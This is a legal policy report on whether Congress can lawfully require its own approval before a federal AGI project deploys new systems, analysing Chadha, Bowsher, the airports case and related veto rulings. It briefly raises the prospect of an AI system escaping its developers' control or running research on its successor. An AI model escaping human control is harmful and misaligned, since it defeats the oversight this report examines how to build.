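# Can Congress hold a veto over a federal AGI project? The constitutional limits

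## The question and the constitutional rules behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Private companies are trying to build it, and some people in Washington think the United States government should build it too, or direct the companies that do. In this report, an AGI project is a federal programme to build AGI that is run or directed by the executive branch, which the President heads. Such a programme would give a few people a great deal of power. Some of its critics, and some people who only think it may happen, want the President to need someone else's agreement before the project's largest decisions take effect. Congress is the obvious choice. But the Constitution limits how Congress can act, and a statute that relies on a method the Constitution doesn't allow may leave the President free to make those decisions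 alone.

### The proposals, and what exists now

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed as its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. It defines AGI more strictly than usual, as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

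In particular, the commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear authority, and the funding to go with it, to contract with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in a system that makes suppliers fill government orders before all others. Both measures would expand the executive branch's powers without giving Congress a role in deciding how to use the AGI system once it works. If anything, multiyear authority would weaken the control Congress gets from making agencies request money every year.

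Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to the others, told Axios in February 2025 that the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That answer treats the American government as a single actor, but anyone worried about the President would want to know which part of it would hold the system. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, Kuiken was vice chair, and Randall Schriver, who had defended the idea in the same interview, was chair.

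The fear is that such a project would answer to the President alone. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by former diplomat Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, comes close to stating this fear. Chessen and Martell want a national AGI programme that is public and civilian, like the Apollo moon programme, because they think democracy depends on spreading power out and secret, centralised development would concentrate it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous if it does. The project should have plans ready for emergencies, including an "internal power grab", and Congress should give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve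 or disapprove key decisions, such as training a new model or widening what a system may do.

A better approval process would not satisfy every critic. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, objected to the commission's plan because, he argued, nobody knows how to control AGI. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the race to build it a suicide race. If he is right, a vote before deployment comes too late, because the danger lies in building AGI. The case for congressional approval is strongest for people who think the government could control an AGI but worry about which officials would give it orders.

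As of early December 2026, the federal government has announced no AGI project. The nearest large programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems, according to the official page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies have committed over $5 billion across 278 projects. By comparison, Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today.

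The other candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal AI effort. On 29 September 2026 President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence", signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. The task force followed on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists its members: Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to the President and the White House chief of staff. It is unclear what they may do, because the President outlined no specific actions or oversight, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted on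 5 October.

So far the administration has preferred agreements with AI companies to commands. The companies signed a voluntary accord in September, and the Vice President praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But a larger federal role has some unexpected supporters. In June the President was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* would start with Congress instead, where a special committee drawn from both chambers would address the danger of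 AI that automates AI research.

A President might be able to start an AGI project without asking Congress. The Defense Production Act already allows the President to make companies accept contracts for national defence and to control the distribution of scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that, read literally, those powers might let the government monopolise the computing resources that frontier AI needs, though lawyers dispute how far they would extend in practice. This matters for any approval scheme because Congress can attach a condition to the project only by passing a statute, and its best chance to do so is when the President wants something from Congress.

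### How Congress makes law, and what falls short of it

Article I of the Constitution gives the legislative power to Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Both chambers must pass a bill in identical words, a requirement called bicameralism. The bill must then go to the President, a requirement called presentment. The President can sign the bill or veto it by returning it with objections, and Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the President neither signs nor returns the bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has prevented its return by adjourning.

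With every seat filled and every member voting, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain a veto. Suppose the President wants to deploy a new system and most of Congress does not. A bill to forbid the deployment could pass both chambers comfortably, the President could veto it, and the deployment would go ahead with the support of just over a third of one chamber. The bill may not even reach the President, since Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on most legislation. Anyone who wants Congress to have a real say over deployments will look for something quicker than a law, or something the President cannot veto.

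Congress has other instruments, and their names are confusing. A joint resolution passes both chambers and goes to the President, as a bill does, and has the same legal force once the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The exception is a joint resolution proposing a constitutional amendment, which goes to the states instead. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers but never goes to the President, so it is not law. Congress uses it for matters such as its own budget targets. A simple resolution passes only one chamber.

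A clause of Article I requires that, besides bills, every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both chambers go to the President, except a vote to adjourn. James Madison had worried at the Constitutional Convention that Congress might avoid the President's veto by calling a bill by another name. Yet Congress passes concurrent resolutions without presenting them to the President, so the clause cannot cover everything the two chambers do together. The hard case is the legislative veto, a power that an earlier statute gives to one chamber, both chambers or a committee to block an executive decision without passing a new law. Its defenders can argue that the President could have refused the arrangement when the earlier statute came up for signature.

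### The President and the President's officers

Article II vests "the executive Power" in a President. It makes the President commander in chief of the armed forces, lets the President demand written opinions from the heads of departments, and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The President makes treaties and appoints ambassadors, judges and other officers with the Senate's advice and consent.

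These are large powers, but many of them depend on what Congress provides. Congress creates the departments and decides what most officers may do. It raises the armies that the President commands and makes the rules that govern them, and no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. An AGI project would involve the powers of both branches. It would spend money that Congress appropriates, under statutes that Congress writes, and it might produce something that a commander in chief would want to use in a war.

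The rules on appointment come from a single sentence of Article II. The President nominates the principal officers of the United States, such as Cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. For lesser officials, whom the Constitution calls inferior officers, Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them without Senate confirmation. The White House chief of staff, to whom the Super Intelligence Force reports, is an adviser and takes up the post without a Senate vote.

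The Constitution's only rule for removing an executive officer is impeachment, in which the House brings charges by majority vote and the Senate convicts by a two-thirds vote. Practice and the courts have supplied other rules. Most senior executive officials serve at will, which means the President can dismiss them for any reason or none. Congress has given members of some boards and commissions for-cause protection by statute, so the President may dismiss them only for a listed reason, such as neglect of duty. Supporters of the unitary executive reject such protection because they hold that all executive power belongs to the President, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it.

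An approval scheme depends almost entirely on who can remove the official who grants approval. An official whom the President can dismiss for refusing a deployment may be no check at all. But if Congress could dismiss the official, one might fairly ask whether it had kept the decision for itself.

### A statute with a blank in it

It helps to have one law in view. Suppose that Congress passes, and the President signs, a statute that creates an AGI project, funds it and adds one condition:

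> The AGI project may not begin a major deployment until X agrees.

A major deployment means putting a new AI system from the project to a consequential use, and the statute would have to define which uses those are. Handing a system the defence of military networks would surely count. The drafters would also have to consider internal uses, such as letting a system run the research on its own successor. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the laboratory uses it, if its developers misuse it, a thief copies it or it escapes their control. A definition that covered only public releases would miss these harms.

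Lawyers call such a condition a concurrence requirement, since one official or body may act only if another agrees. Whether the requirement is constitutional depends on who must agree. Here are nine possibilities, with what agreement might look like in each case.

| X | What agreement might look like |
|---|---|
| One chamber of Congress | A majority vote in the House or in the Senate |
| Both chambers, by concurrent resolution | A majority vote in each, with nothing sent to the President |
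| A group of congressional leaders | Signatures from, say, the Speaker of the House and the party leaders in both chambers |
| The Comptroller General | A written approval from the legislative officer who heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress |
| A new Act of Congress | A law for that one deployment, which the President signs or Congress passes over a veto |
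| A bipartisan board | A majority vote of members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with a limit on seats for either party |
| Two Cabinet officers | The consent of, say, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy |
| A judge | An order from a federal court, rather as the police apply for a search warrant |
| A state governor | The consent of the governor of the state where the project has its data centre |

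A drafter could also reverse the condition so that a deployment may begin after sixty days unless X objects. Politically, that is a very different law, because the project can then go ahead if X does nothing. A report-and-wait provision is a milder version without X. The project would notify Congress, wait sixty days and then go ahead, unless Congress had passed a law against it in that time.

Poor drafting could also give the President the project without the check. When a court strikes down one part of a statute, it must decide whether the rest stands, a question known as severability. If Congress wrote an unconstitutional condition, a court might strike it and leave the funding and contracting powers in place, a result Congress might never have accepted.

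People who have thought about how to share such decisions disagree about nearly every row of the table. The orthodox view, which the Supreme Court adopted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), is that Congress may block an executive decision only by passing a law. Others argue that the legislative veto should be lawful because a President accepted it as a term of the original statute. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has proposed requiring a separate statute for each major deployment. Defenders of presidential power answer that some decisions, above all in war, belong to the President regardless of any statute. Still others would leave Congress out of individual decisions and share approval among officials outside Congress. Their approach depends heavily on how well those officials are protected from dismissal, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a federal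 trade commissioner.

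## The view that Congress may block a deployment only by passing a law

On the orthodox view, once Congress has given the executive branch a power, it can undo a use of that power only by passing another law. A vote has no legal force, however large the majority, unless both houses pass the measure and it is presented to the president. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which concerned a man who had overstayed a student visa.

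### The deportation of Jagdish Chadha

Chadha, who came from Kenya and held a British passport, entered the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. When the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) moved to deport him, he conceded he was deportable and asked for relief under a statute that let the Attorney General suspend deportations. Applicants needed at least seven years' residence in the country, good character, and proof that deportation would cause extreme hardship. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that he met all three conditions and suspended the deportation.

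The statute also required the Attorney General to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could overrule it by a simple resolution until the end of its next session. For a year and a half, neither chamber acted on Chadha's suspension. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution to overrule the suspensions granted to Chadha and five other people. Eilberg told the House that a committee had reviewed 340 cases and thought these six did not meet the statute's requirements, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution on 16 December without debate or a recorded vote, and before members had a printed copy. It did not send the resolution to the Senate or the President, because the statute required a vote in only one chamber.

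The INS carried out the House's order but agreed with Chadha that it was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate were left to defend the statute in court. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha in June 1983. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices, and Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on a narrower ground. Justice Byron White dissented, defending the legislative veto as lawful and almost indispensable.

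### The majority's argument

Burger did not dispute that the veto was useful. Congress had written 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, more than half of them since 1970. The majority took this growth as a reason to examine the veto more closely. Burger reasoned that if the Constitution prescribes one procedure, an easier one is void even if it works well and Congress has used it for fifty years. The framers knew their procedure would be slow, and they chose it because they had lived under a government whose arbitrary acts went unchecked.

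The Court's majority reasoned that presentment lets the President defend the executive branch against Congress and protects the public from hasty or foolish laws, while bicameralism stops a temporary majority in one chamber from making law by itself. A resolution that skips both steps gives the public neither protection, and the House's treatment of Chadha was a fair example of what can happen without them.

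But the two requirements apply only to legislative acts, and the majority accepted that not everything a chamber does is one. A chamber can, for instance, adopt rules for its own proceedings without anyone else's approval. The case therefore depended on whether the House's resolution was a legislative act. The Supreme Court held that a chamber legislates when its action is meant to change, and does change, the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of anyone outside the legislative branch. The resolution plainly did this, because it required the Attorney General to deport Chadha when he would otherwise have had to cancel the proceedings against him.

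Burger gave three more reasons to call the resolution legislative. One was that, without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the Attorney General to deport Chadha only by passing a law, if at all.

Another reason was that Congress had already passed a law letting the Attorney General decide. A later vote to overrule the Attorney General was a new policy decision, and Congress had to abide by its grant of authority until it changed or withdrew that grant by law.

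Burger's last reason came from the Constitution's own exceptions. In four cases its text lets one chamber act alone, with binding force and no presidential veto:

- The House may impeach an official.
- The Senate may try an impeached official and convict.
- The Senate may approve or reject the President's appointments.
- The Senate may approve or reject treaties.

The drafters evidently knew how to give one chamber a power of its own when they wanted to, so the majority refused to infer a fifth such power. The Senate may therefore refuse to confirm an AGI project's director if the post requires confirmation, but the Constitution's text gives it no similar power to block what the director later decides to deploy.

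Lawyers for Congress asked why, if changing a person's legal position is legislation, the Attorney General could change Chadha's without a vote in either chamber. Burger answered for the majority that the Attorney General acted within limits set by a statute that had gone through the full legislative procedure. A court could check whether he had stayed within those limits, and Congress could repeal the power. The House's resolution was subject to no such check. Burger's answer is sound where the statute sets a real standard and somebody can sue to enforce it. It would be weaker for an AGI project whose decisions were secret and whose statute said only that the director may deploy systems "in the national interest".

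The majority also rejected the argument that a President had accepted the veto by signing the statute that created it. Courts strike down laws that Presidents have signed, and a statute cannot amend Article I. In any case, eleven Presidents from Wilson to Reagan had objected to such vetoes, sometimes while signing the bills that contained them.

### Justice Powell's narrower ground

In *INS v. Chadha*, Justice Powell thought the Supreme Court majority had decided far too much. He objected that the House had acted as a judge rather than making a general rule. It had found that six named people did not meet the conditions in a statute, after officials had found that they did. A court or an agency would have had to give Chadha a lawyer's help if he wanted it and a hearing before a neutral decision-maker, but the House did not have to provide either. Powell recalled that state legislatures had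 abused the same kind of power before the Constitution was written to prevent it. He added in a footnote that whether a legislative veto is valid might depend on its context, and that he would hesitate to condemn every veto because of one unusual case.

The majority replied that the House had not taken over a court's job. No court had ever reviewed a decision to let someone stay in the country, because nobody on the losing side had a right to appeal.

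Powell's approach would leave Congress more room to veto deployments. If the House voted against using a new system because it thought doing so was unwise, it would be judging a policy rather than a person. If it voted that one company's system had failed the safety tests written into the statute, it would come closer to what it did to Chadha. But no other justice joined Powell's opinion, and lower courts must follow the majority's rule.

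### From one chamber to two, and down to committees

The clause in Chadha's case was part of one immigration law and gave the veto to one chamber of Congress. Rulings from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, show that the reasoning applies more broadly. The court struck down three kinds of legislative veto in 1982, the year before the Supreme Court ruled.

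The first was a one-chamber veto over a regulation, in the D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Energy Council of America v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1982). Congress had told the commission to write a rule that would make industrial users bear more of the rising price of natural gas. The rule would take effect unless either chamber objected within thirty days. The House objected in May 1980, by 369 votes to 34. Most supporters of the veto accepted that the commission had followed its instructions, but they wanted to reconsider the policy because the energy market had changed.

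Congress's defenders made two arguments in that case that would come up again in any dispute over deployments. The first was that the rule was only a proposal, which either chamber could reject just as it can reject a bill. Judge Malcolm Wilkey answered that a bill dies if Congress does nothing, whereas this rule would have become law. The defenders also suggested that the absence of an objection was a condition on the rule's taking effect. Wilkey replied that Congress could then attach the same condition to every right in every statute, which would let either chamber repeal any law by itself. His reply also applies to the example statute, which is written as a condition. Congress can make a deployment depend on many things, but calling a chamber's vote a condition does not exempt it from Article I.

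The next veto let Congress reject trade rules written by the Federal Trade Commission if both chambers voted to do so, and in May 1982 they rejected one. Eight judges of the D.C. Circuit, sitting together, unanimously struck down that veto in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc*, for the reasons Wilkey had given. The second chamber's vote satisfied bicameralism but not presentment, which requires Congress to send the measure to the President.

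Both cases were pending at the Supreme Court when it decided *Chadha*. Thirteen days later, in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), the Court affirmed both rulings without hearing argument or giving reasons. Only Justice White wrote an opinion, in dissent. A summary affirmance binds lower courts on the result but carries less weight with the justices than a reasoned opinion, so the extension to two-chamber vetoes has slightly weaker authority behind it than the original rule. Still, the *Chadha* majority relied on presentment as well as bicameralism, and it is hard to see how a measure that never went to the President could meet the presentment requirement.

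The third case comes closest to the example statute. In funding the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for 1983, Congress barred it from spending any of the money on reorganisation before January "without the prior approval of the Committees on Appropriations". HUD wanted to cut about 181 jobs immediately. In *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO, et al. v. Samuel R. Pierce* (1982), three D.C. Circuit judges found the condition unconstitutional on either of two readings. If it let a committee stop spending that the law otherwise allowed, it was a legislative veto held by even fewer members than usual. If the statute banned the spending and let the committees lift the ban, it gave them a power to make law. Involving a committee from each chamber did not solve the problem, because neither chamber would have voted. The court struck down the ban along with the approval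 clause, which left HUD free to reorganise.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide federal agencies, took the same position on the HUD clause. Its *Constitutionality of Committee Approval Provision in Department of Housing and Urban Development* concluded that the clause had no binding legal effect and could not stop the Secretary from going ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* reads the law just as broadly, saying that the Supreme Court's ruling disposed of every form of the legislative veto, including one that a single committee chairman could use. Congress nevertheless keeps writing committee vetoes into statutes, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* points out, and agencies often respect them.

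### Three versions of the example statute

Suppose a statute bars the AGI project from beginning a major deployment until the House agrees. This differs slightly from the arrangement in Chadha's case, where the executive branch could go ahead unless a chamber objected. A defender of the House's role might argue that the House isn't legislating when it votes no or never votes, because the ban was already in the statute that the President signed and nobody's legal position changes.

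If a statute forbids deployment until the House agrees, a House vote lets the project's director lawfully do what the statute had forbidden. One chamber has then lifted a ban that both chambers and a President imposed. The D.C. Circuit objected to this in the HUD case, where it thought it was perhaps more natural to read the statute as a ban that could be lifted with permission. The choice between "not until the House agrees" and "unless the House objects" therefore matters a good deal politically but does not fix the constitutional problem, because the House legislates alone in both cases.

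Requiring a concurrent resolution would involve the Senate but still leave out the President. Even a unanimous vote of both chambers would not be enough, because Congress can override a veto only after the President has had a chance to issue one. Congress tried a similar scheme in a 1948 law, which barred the Attorney General from canceling a deportation unless both chambers approved by concurrent resolution. A House committee soon called the arrangement unworkable because it meant voting on thousands of individual cases a year. An AGI project might ask for approval only a few times a year, which would make the workload bearable but would not fix the constitutional defect.

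Many members of Congress would probably prefer a committee veto. A few legislators with security clearances could hear classified evidence and decide within days. Legally, it is the weakest of the three options because it omits both the President and a full vote of either chamber. Requiring approval from one committee in each chamber, as the HUD condition did, does not help.

The orthodox view leaves Congress with other tools. The Supreme Court spoke favourably of report-and-wait provisions because they only give Congress time to pass a law if it objects. It also named reporting duties and time limits on an agency's authority as lawful means of control. If the project's authority to deploy new systems expired every two years, the President would need Congress to pass a law to renew it, and either chamber could block renewal by doing nothing. But a refusal to renew would decide the fate of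 the whole programme, not just one deployment.

### A deployment that stays inside government

The most promising way around the rule starts from the wording of the test. If the House blocks the project from letting a new system run the research on its successor inside a government laboratory, nobody faces deportation or pays a different price for gas, and no member of the public gains or loses a legal right. Perhaps, then, the vote is closer to an instruction within the government than to a legislative act, and Article I does not apply to it.

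Strauss (1983), in *Was There a Baby in the Bathwater*, drew a distinction of this kind between vetoes over regulation and vetoes in the direct political dealings between Congress and the President. He argued that only vetoes over regulation raised the difficulties that troubled the justices, and that they need not have ruled on any others. Weitzman (2021) has used the distinction to defend a congressional veto over declarations of national emergency. In Weitzman's account, a "political" veto checks the President in person rather than an agency, concerns the internal arrangements of government rather than rules for the public, and forms part of a bargain in which Congress hands over more power than it otherwise would. Such bargains are often in defence or foreign affairs, where courts are reluctant to step in.

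The example statute only partly fits this description. Congress would be giving the executive branch an extraordinary programme in return for a say over its use, which is the right sort of bargain. But the condition binds the project, which is an agency, rather than the President. A drafter relying on Strauss would do better to require the President to order each major deployment personally and subject that order to the veto. The drafter would also have to limit the veto to internal uses, giving up control over systems that deal with the public.

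Some judges also left open whether every legislative veto was unconstitutional. In the gas case, Wilkey declined to decide whether Congress could veto a President's plans to reorganise the executive branch, or decisions on defence and foreign affairs. He noted that Presidents had generally accepted vetoes over reorganisation plans, on limited grounds, and that vetoes over defence and foreign affairs raised the further question of which branch had power to act at all. After the HUD ruling, Judges Patricia Wald and Abner Mikva wanted the full court to rehear the case. They pointed out that the D.C. Circuit panel had issued its opinion the day after oral argument. They also argued that a veto over a department's own structure differed from a veto over regulations and deserved a closer look.

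But the test gives this argument little support. When the Supreme Court listed the people whose rights and duties the House had altered, it included "the Attorney General, Executive Branch officials and Chadha". On this wording, officials count because they are outside the legislative branch. A House vote against a deployment changes the duties of the project's director, who must now leave the system switched off. A defender can answer that the Court did not need to mention officials to decide the case, since Chadha's own rights were at stake. That is true, and it leaves the point open to argument, but a later court would still have to read the test more narrowly than the Supreme Court wrote it.

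The majority's other reasons do not depend on a private person either. Without the veto clause, the House could not order a federal laboratory to leave a system idle unless Congress passed a law. The four cases in which the Constitution lets one chamber act alone do not include a power over the government's internal affairs. The majority recognised that each chamber may settle certain internal matters of its own, but stressed that this power lets a chamber bind only itself. In the HUD case, the D.C. Circuit struck down a committee's power over what was on its face an internal reorganisation.

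Even if a court held that blocking an internal deployment is not legislation, the veto would likely fail because it is an executive act. Deciding when to switch on a government system is part of carrying out the statute that created the project, and carrying out statutes is the executive's job. Wilkey had already held in the gas case that Congress may not make one of its chambers a participant in administration. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) treats this as a separate rule, drawn largely from cases decided after Chadha's, that Congress may not take part in executing a law even when it is not making one. The office works for the executive branch, and the same memorandum told the branch's lawyers that they had a duty to resist encroachment by Congress, but on this point its reading follows the later cases closely.

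A defender of the veto could instead attack the premise. In *The Legislative Veto Decision*, Tribe (1984) doubted that the House's vote on Chadha was necessarily legislative and questioned the general principle that Congress cannot delegate power to itself, although he thought the result in the case might be defensible. If he is right, the objection to a veto over deployments would need a better argument than the majority gave. His criticism has not changed the rule, and Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) still argues for the veto's return.

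Even if an exception for internal uses held up, it would cover less than it seems to. A system that defends military networks may have to monitor or disconnect private contractors. A system that helps the tax authorities choose whom to audit affects the people it chooses. An AGI project that relied on AI companies would have contracts with them, and blocking a deployment could change what the government owed. The most purely internal use is probably having the project's systems do its own research. That use is among those that most worry people who fear losing control of AI, so a veto limited to it would still be worth having.

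The majority's opinion does not settle whether Congress can always block a particular executive decision by passing a law. The justices expressly left open whether a properly enacted statute ordering the deportation of one named person would be constitutional. A statute blocking one deployment would raise a different question, especially in wartime, when the President could claim that the choice of weapons belongs to the commander in chief.

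A court might never hear the case. Chadha could sue because he faced deportation. If the House blocked a system that no member of the public would have used, there might be no plaintiff with a comparable personal stake. In the HUD case, the D.C. Circuit let a congressman sue as a member of the committee whose approval the department had ignored, but the Supreme Court has since made suits by individual legislators much harder. The dispute might therefore stay between Congress and the President. The Office of Legal Counsel says the executive branch has its own duty to apply the Constitution, particularly where courts cannot. Its lawyers would probably tell the project's director that the House's vote had no legal effect and that the deployment could go ahead.

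## Why members and officers of Congress cannot hold the approval power

Since a vote in one chamber cannot block a deployment, the drafters of the example statute might instead require approval from an individual, such as the Speaker or an auditor. A signature or certificate doesn't look much like a law, so perhaps it need not go through the procedure for making one. Individual approval would also offer the speed and secrecy that make a committee veto attractive.

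Congress has tried several versions of this idea, and the courts have rejected most of them, mainly on the ground that Congress cannot give someone it controls a power that Congress could not use itself. Lawyers call a person or body under such control an agent of Congress. It is hard to say how much control is too much, and the courts have given more than one answer.

### The Comptroller General and the deficit

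The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), concerned the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985, a law to balance the budget. The Act set a limit on the federal deficit for each year from 1986, falling to zero in 1991. If the deficit was expected to exceed the limit by more than a set margin, the government had to cut spending across the board, with half the cuts in defence.

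The House suspected that the President's budget office would favour the executive branch when calculating the cuts. The Act therefore had that office and Congress's own budget office send a joint report to the Comptroller General, who headed what was then called the General Accounting Office. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures, formed an independent judgment and reported how much each programme should lose. The President then had to order exactly those cuts.

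Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of the President's signature. A federal employees' union also sued because its members were about to lose a cost-of-living increase. Seven justices agreed that the Comptroller General could not do this job, though two reached that conclusion for different reasons. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the other five, had to establish that Congress controlled the Comptroller General and that the work was executive.

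In deciding who controlled the Comptroller General, Burger gave more weight to the power to remove than to the power to appoint. The President appoints the Comptroller General from a list of three names supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms the appointment. But only Congress can begin a removal, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that finds permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or similarly disgraceful conduct. Burger held that impeachment is the only way Congress may remove an official who carries out the laws. He traced this rule to 1789, when the First Congress, on Madison's advice, declined to give the Senate a role in removing the Secretary of Foreign Affairs.

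Congress had never removed a Comptroller General in the 65 years since it created the office, and the Act's defenders urged the Court to wait until it did. Burger replied that officials who want to keep their jobs will try to please whoever can remove them, so the power influences them even if Congress never uses it. He adopted the lower court's phrase for this, "here-and-now subservience", and said that the impeachment power is no weaker for going unused. He also thought the listed causes for removal gave little protection, because Congress would interpret them and could stretch a word like "inefficiency" to cover many kinds of disagreement.

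Burger also rejected the argument by the Act's defenders that the work was mechanical. The Comptroller General had to judge the facts on which the cuts depended and interpret the Act to decide which calculations it required, and his answer bound the President. Burger wrote that interpreting a law in order to carry it out was "the very essence of 'execution'".

If X in the example statute is the Comptroller General, the same reasoning applies with more force. The Comptroller General would have to decide whether a proposed use counts as a major deployment and whether the system is safe enough for it, and both decisions involve much less arithmetic than a budget. A drafter might try to make the task clerical by having the Comptroller General only certify that a system had scored above a set mark on a named test. The majority left a little room for this, because it found that the budget work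 required judgment and did not say that purely clerical work would also be forbidden. But Congress could write a test that exact into the statute itself, and the project would then need no officer's approval.

The Court also had to choose a remedy. It could have struck out the old removal power and let the Comptroller General go on setting the cuts. Burger refused, because that might have put the office under the President's control, and Congress would probably never have passed such a law. The Act had a fallback clause for use if a court rejected the first procedure. A joint committee would put the two budget offices' figures into a joint resolution, which Congress would vote on without amendments and send to the President. Congress could do the same in an AGI statute, pairing a legally risky form of approval with a plainly lawful one that would take effect if the courts struck down the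 first.

### Two justices who looked past the removal power

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress, but for a different reason. He did not believe that a limited and unused removal power made anyone subservient. He pointed out that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for much the same causes, yet everyone regarded them as independent of the President.

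Stevens found the Comptroller General's duties decisive. The Comptroller General owed most of his investigative duties to Congress. Committees could order reports and demand help, and his office could lend them staff for up to a year. Stevens wrote that, in practice, the office worked almost as a permanent staff for Congress.

Stevens also doubted that anyone could sort government powers neatly into executive and legislative ones. Under the fallback clause, Congress would make the same budget cuts itself by joint resolution, and everybody would call that legislation, so the label seemed to depend on who made the cuts. He asked instead whether the decision made policy that would "bind the Nation". In his view, Congress may hand such decisions to an executive department or an independent agency, because it then gives up part of its own power. If it keeps them for itself, it must pass a law,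 and it cannot avoid this by appointing a delegate of its own, such as the Speaker of the House or the director of the Congressional Budget Office.

If Congress amended the law so that only the President could dismiss the Comptroller General, the office might be free to approve deployments under Burger's reasoning. Under Stevens's, it would still be disqualified for as long as it worked mainly for Congress. Burger's view had five votes in 1986 and Stevens's had two, but Stevens wrote for the Court in the next important case.

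In dissent, Justice White attacked the premise that Congress controlled the office. The removal law required a joint resolution, so Congress needed either the President's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. Either way, it would be following the procedure the Court had demanded in *INS v. Chadha*. Without the President's signature, removal would be harder than impeachment, which does not need two-thirds of the House.

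History also supported White's position. In 1920 President Wilson vetoed a bill that would have let Congress remove the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, and Congress rewrote it to give the President a role in removal. Burger had quoted speeches in which members boasted of their control over the office, but White noted that they all predated that change. Congress could also cut any official's budget or abolish the post, and nobody thought this made every official its agent.

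Burger answered the point about signatures in a footnote. He reasoned that because Congress can override a veto, it can remove the Comptroller General against the President's wishes, so the power belongs to Congress alone. That is formally correct but does little to answer White's point that Congress could rarely do this. Burger's better argument was that the separation of powers should not depend on a judge's estimate of how well an official gets on with Congress.

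Justice White was probably right that the Comptroller General, with a single fifteen-year term and little to fear from anyone, was among the most independent officials in Washington. That independence would make the office a tempting place to put the approval power, because a President who wanted to deploy a system could not dismiss the person who refused. But the majority's rule prevents Congress from giving the office that power.

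### Nine members of Congress and two airports

The next attempt put members of Congress themselves in charge. In 1986 the federal government owned National and Dulles, the main Virginia airports serving Washington, and wanted to lease them to a regional authority that could borrow money to modernise them. National was much closer to the Capitol, and some members of the House worried that the authority would move flights to Dulles. Congress allowed the lease on condition that the authority set up a Board of Review made up of nine members of Congress, eight of them from committees that dealt with transport. The board could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive.

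The Justice Department had warned Congress that an earlier draft, which gave the veto to three representatives, three senators and the Comptroller General, was clearly unconstitutional. The final version therefore said that the nine members would serve "in their individual capacities", as representatives of people who used the airports.

In the House debate, one supporter of the law had said, "We are getting our cake and eating it too." Six Supreme Court justices struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, observed that the law required board members to sit on specified congressional committees but did not require them to use the airports.

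The authority formally appointed the nine board members, but it had to choose from lists that the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore supplied, and a list could contain exactly as many names as there were seats. A member who lost their committee post would also lose their board seat. So Congress controlled both appointment and removal, regardless of the capacity in which the members were said to serve.

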